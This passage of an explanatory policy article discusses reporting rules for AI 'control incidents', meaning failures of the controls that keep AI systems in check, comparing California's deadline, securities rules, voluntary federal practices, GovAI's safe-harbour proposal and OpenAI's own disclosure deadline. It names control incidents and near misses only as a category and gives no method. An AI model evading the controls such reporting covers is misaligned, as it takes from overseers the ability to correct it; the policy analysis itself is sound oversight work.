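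"Immediately" also doesn't specify when the time limit begins. California's runs from the day the developer discovers an incident, and the securities rule's runs from the day the company decides the incident is material. Under either rule, a slow investigation postpones the deadline.

The day after the meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. Their definition of a control incident is broader than California's because it doesn't require an injury. The practices also cover near misses, but exclude cases where an outsider's instructions were the main cause. The agencies recommend that developers preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. Following the practices would produce most of the information that GovAI wants, but a developer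 that ignores them faces no penalty.

Hoefer observes that a developer that follows the federal practices may face legal risk, because a plaintiff or prosecutor could use its candid account against it. GovAI suggests that governments pilot safe harbours for early reports. The federal practices could gain some force through California, which can accept a federal reporting standard in place of its own, but a voluntary standard would be a poor substitute.

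Developers can also bind themselves, as OpenAI has done by setting its own deadline for disclosing incidents. The penalty for missing it is mostly embarrassment. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive safety claims, as CNA explains, so a company that advertised a deadline and knowingly ignored it would run some legal risk. If the company wrote the deadline into its California framework, missing it could also bring a fine. But outsiders would learn of a missed deadline only through a leak, a victim or an auditor.
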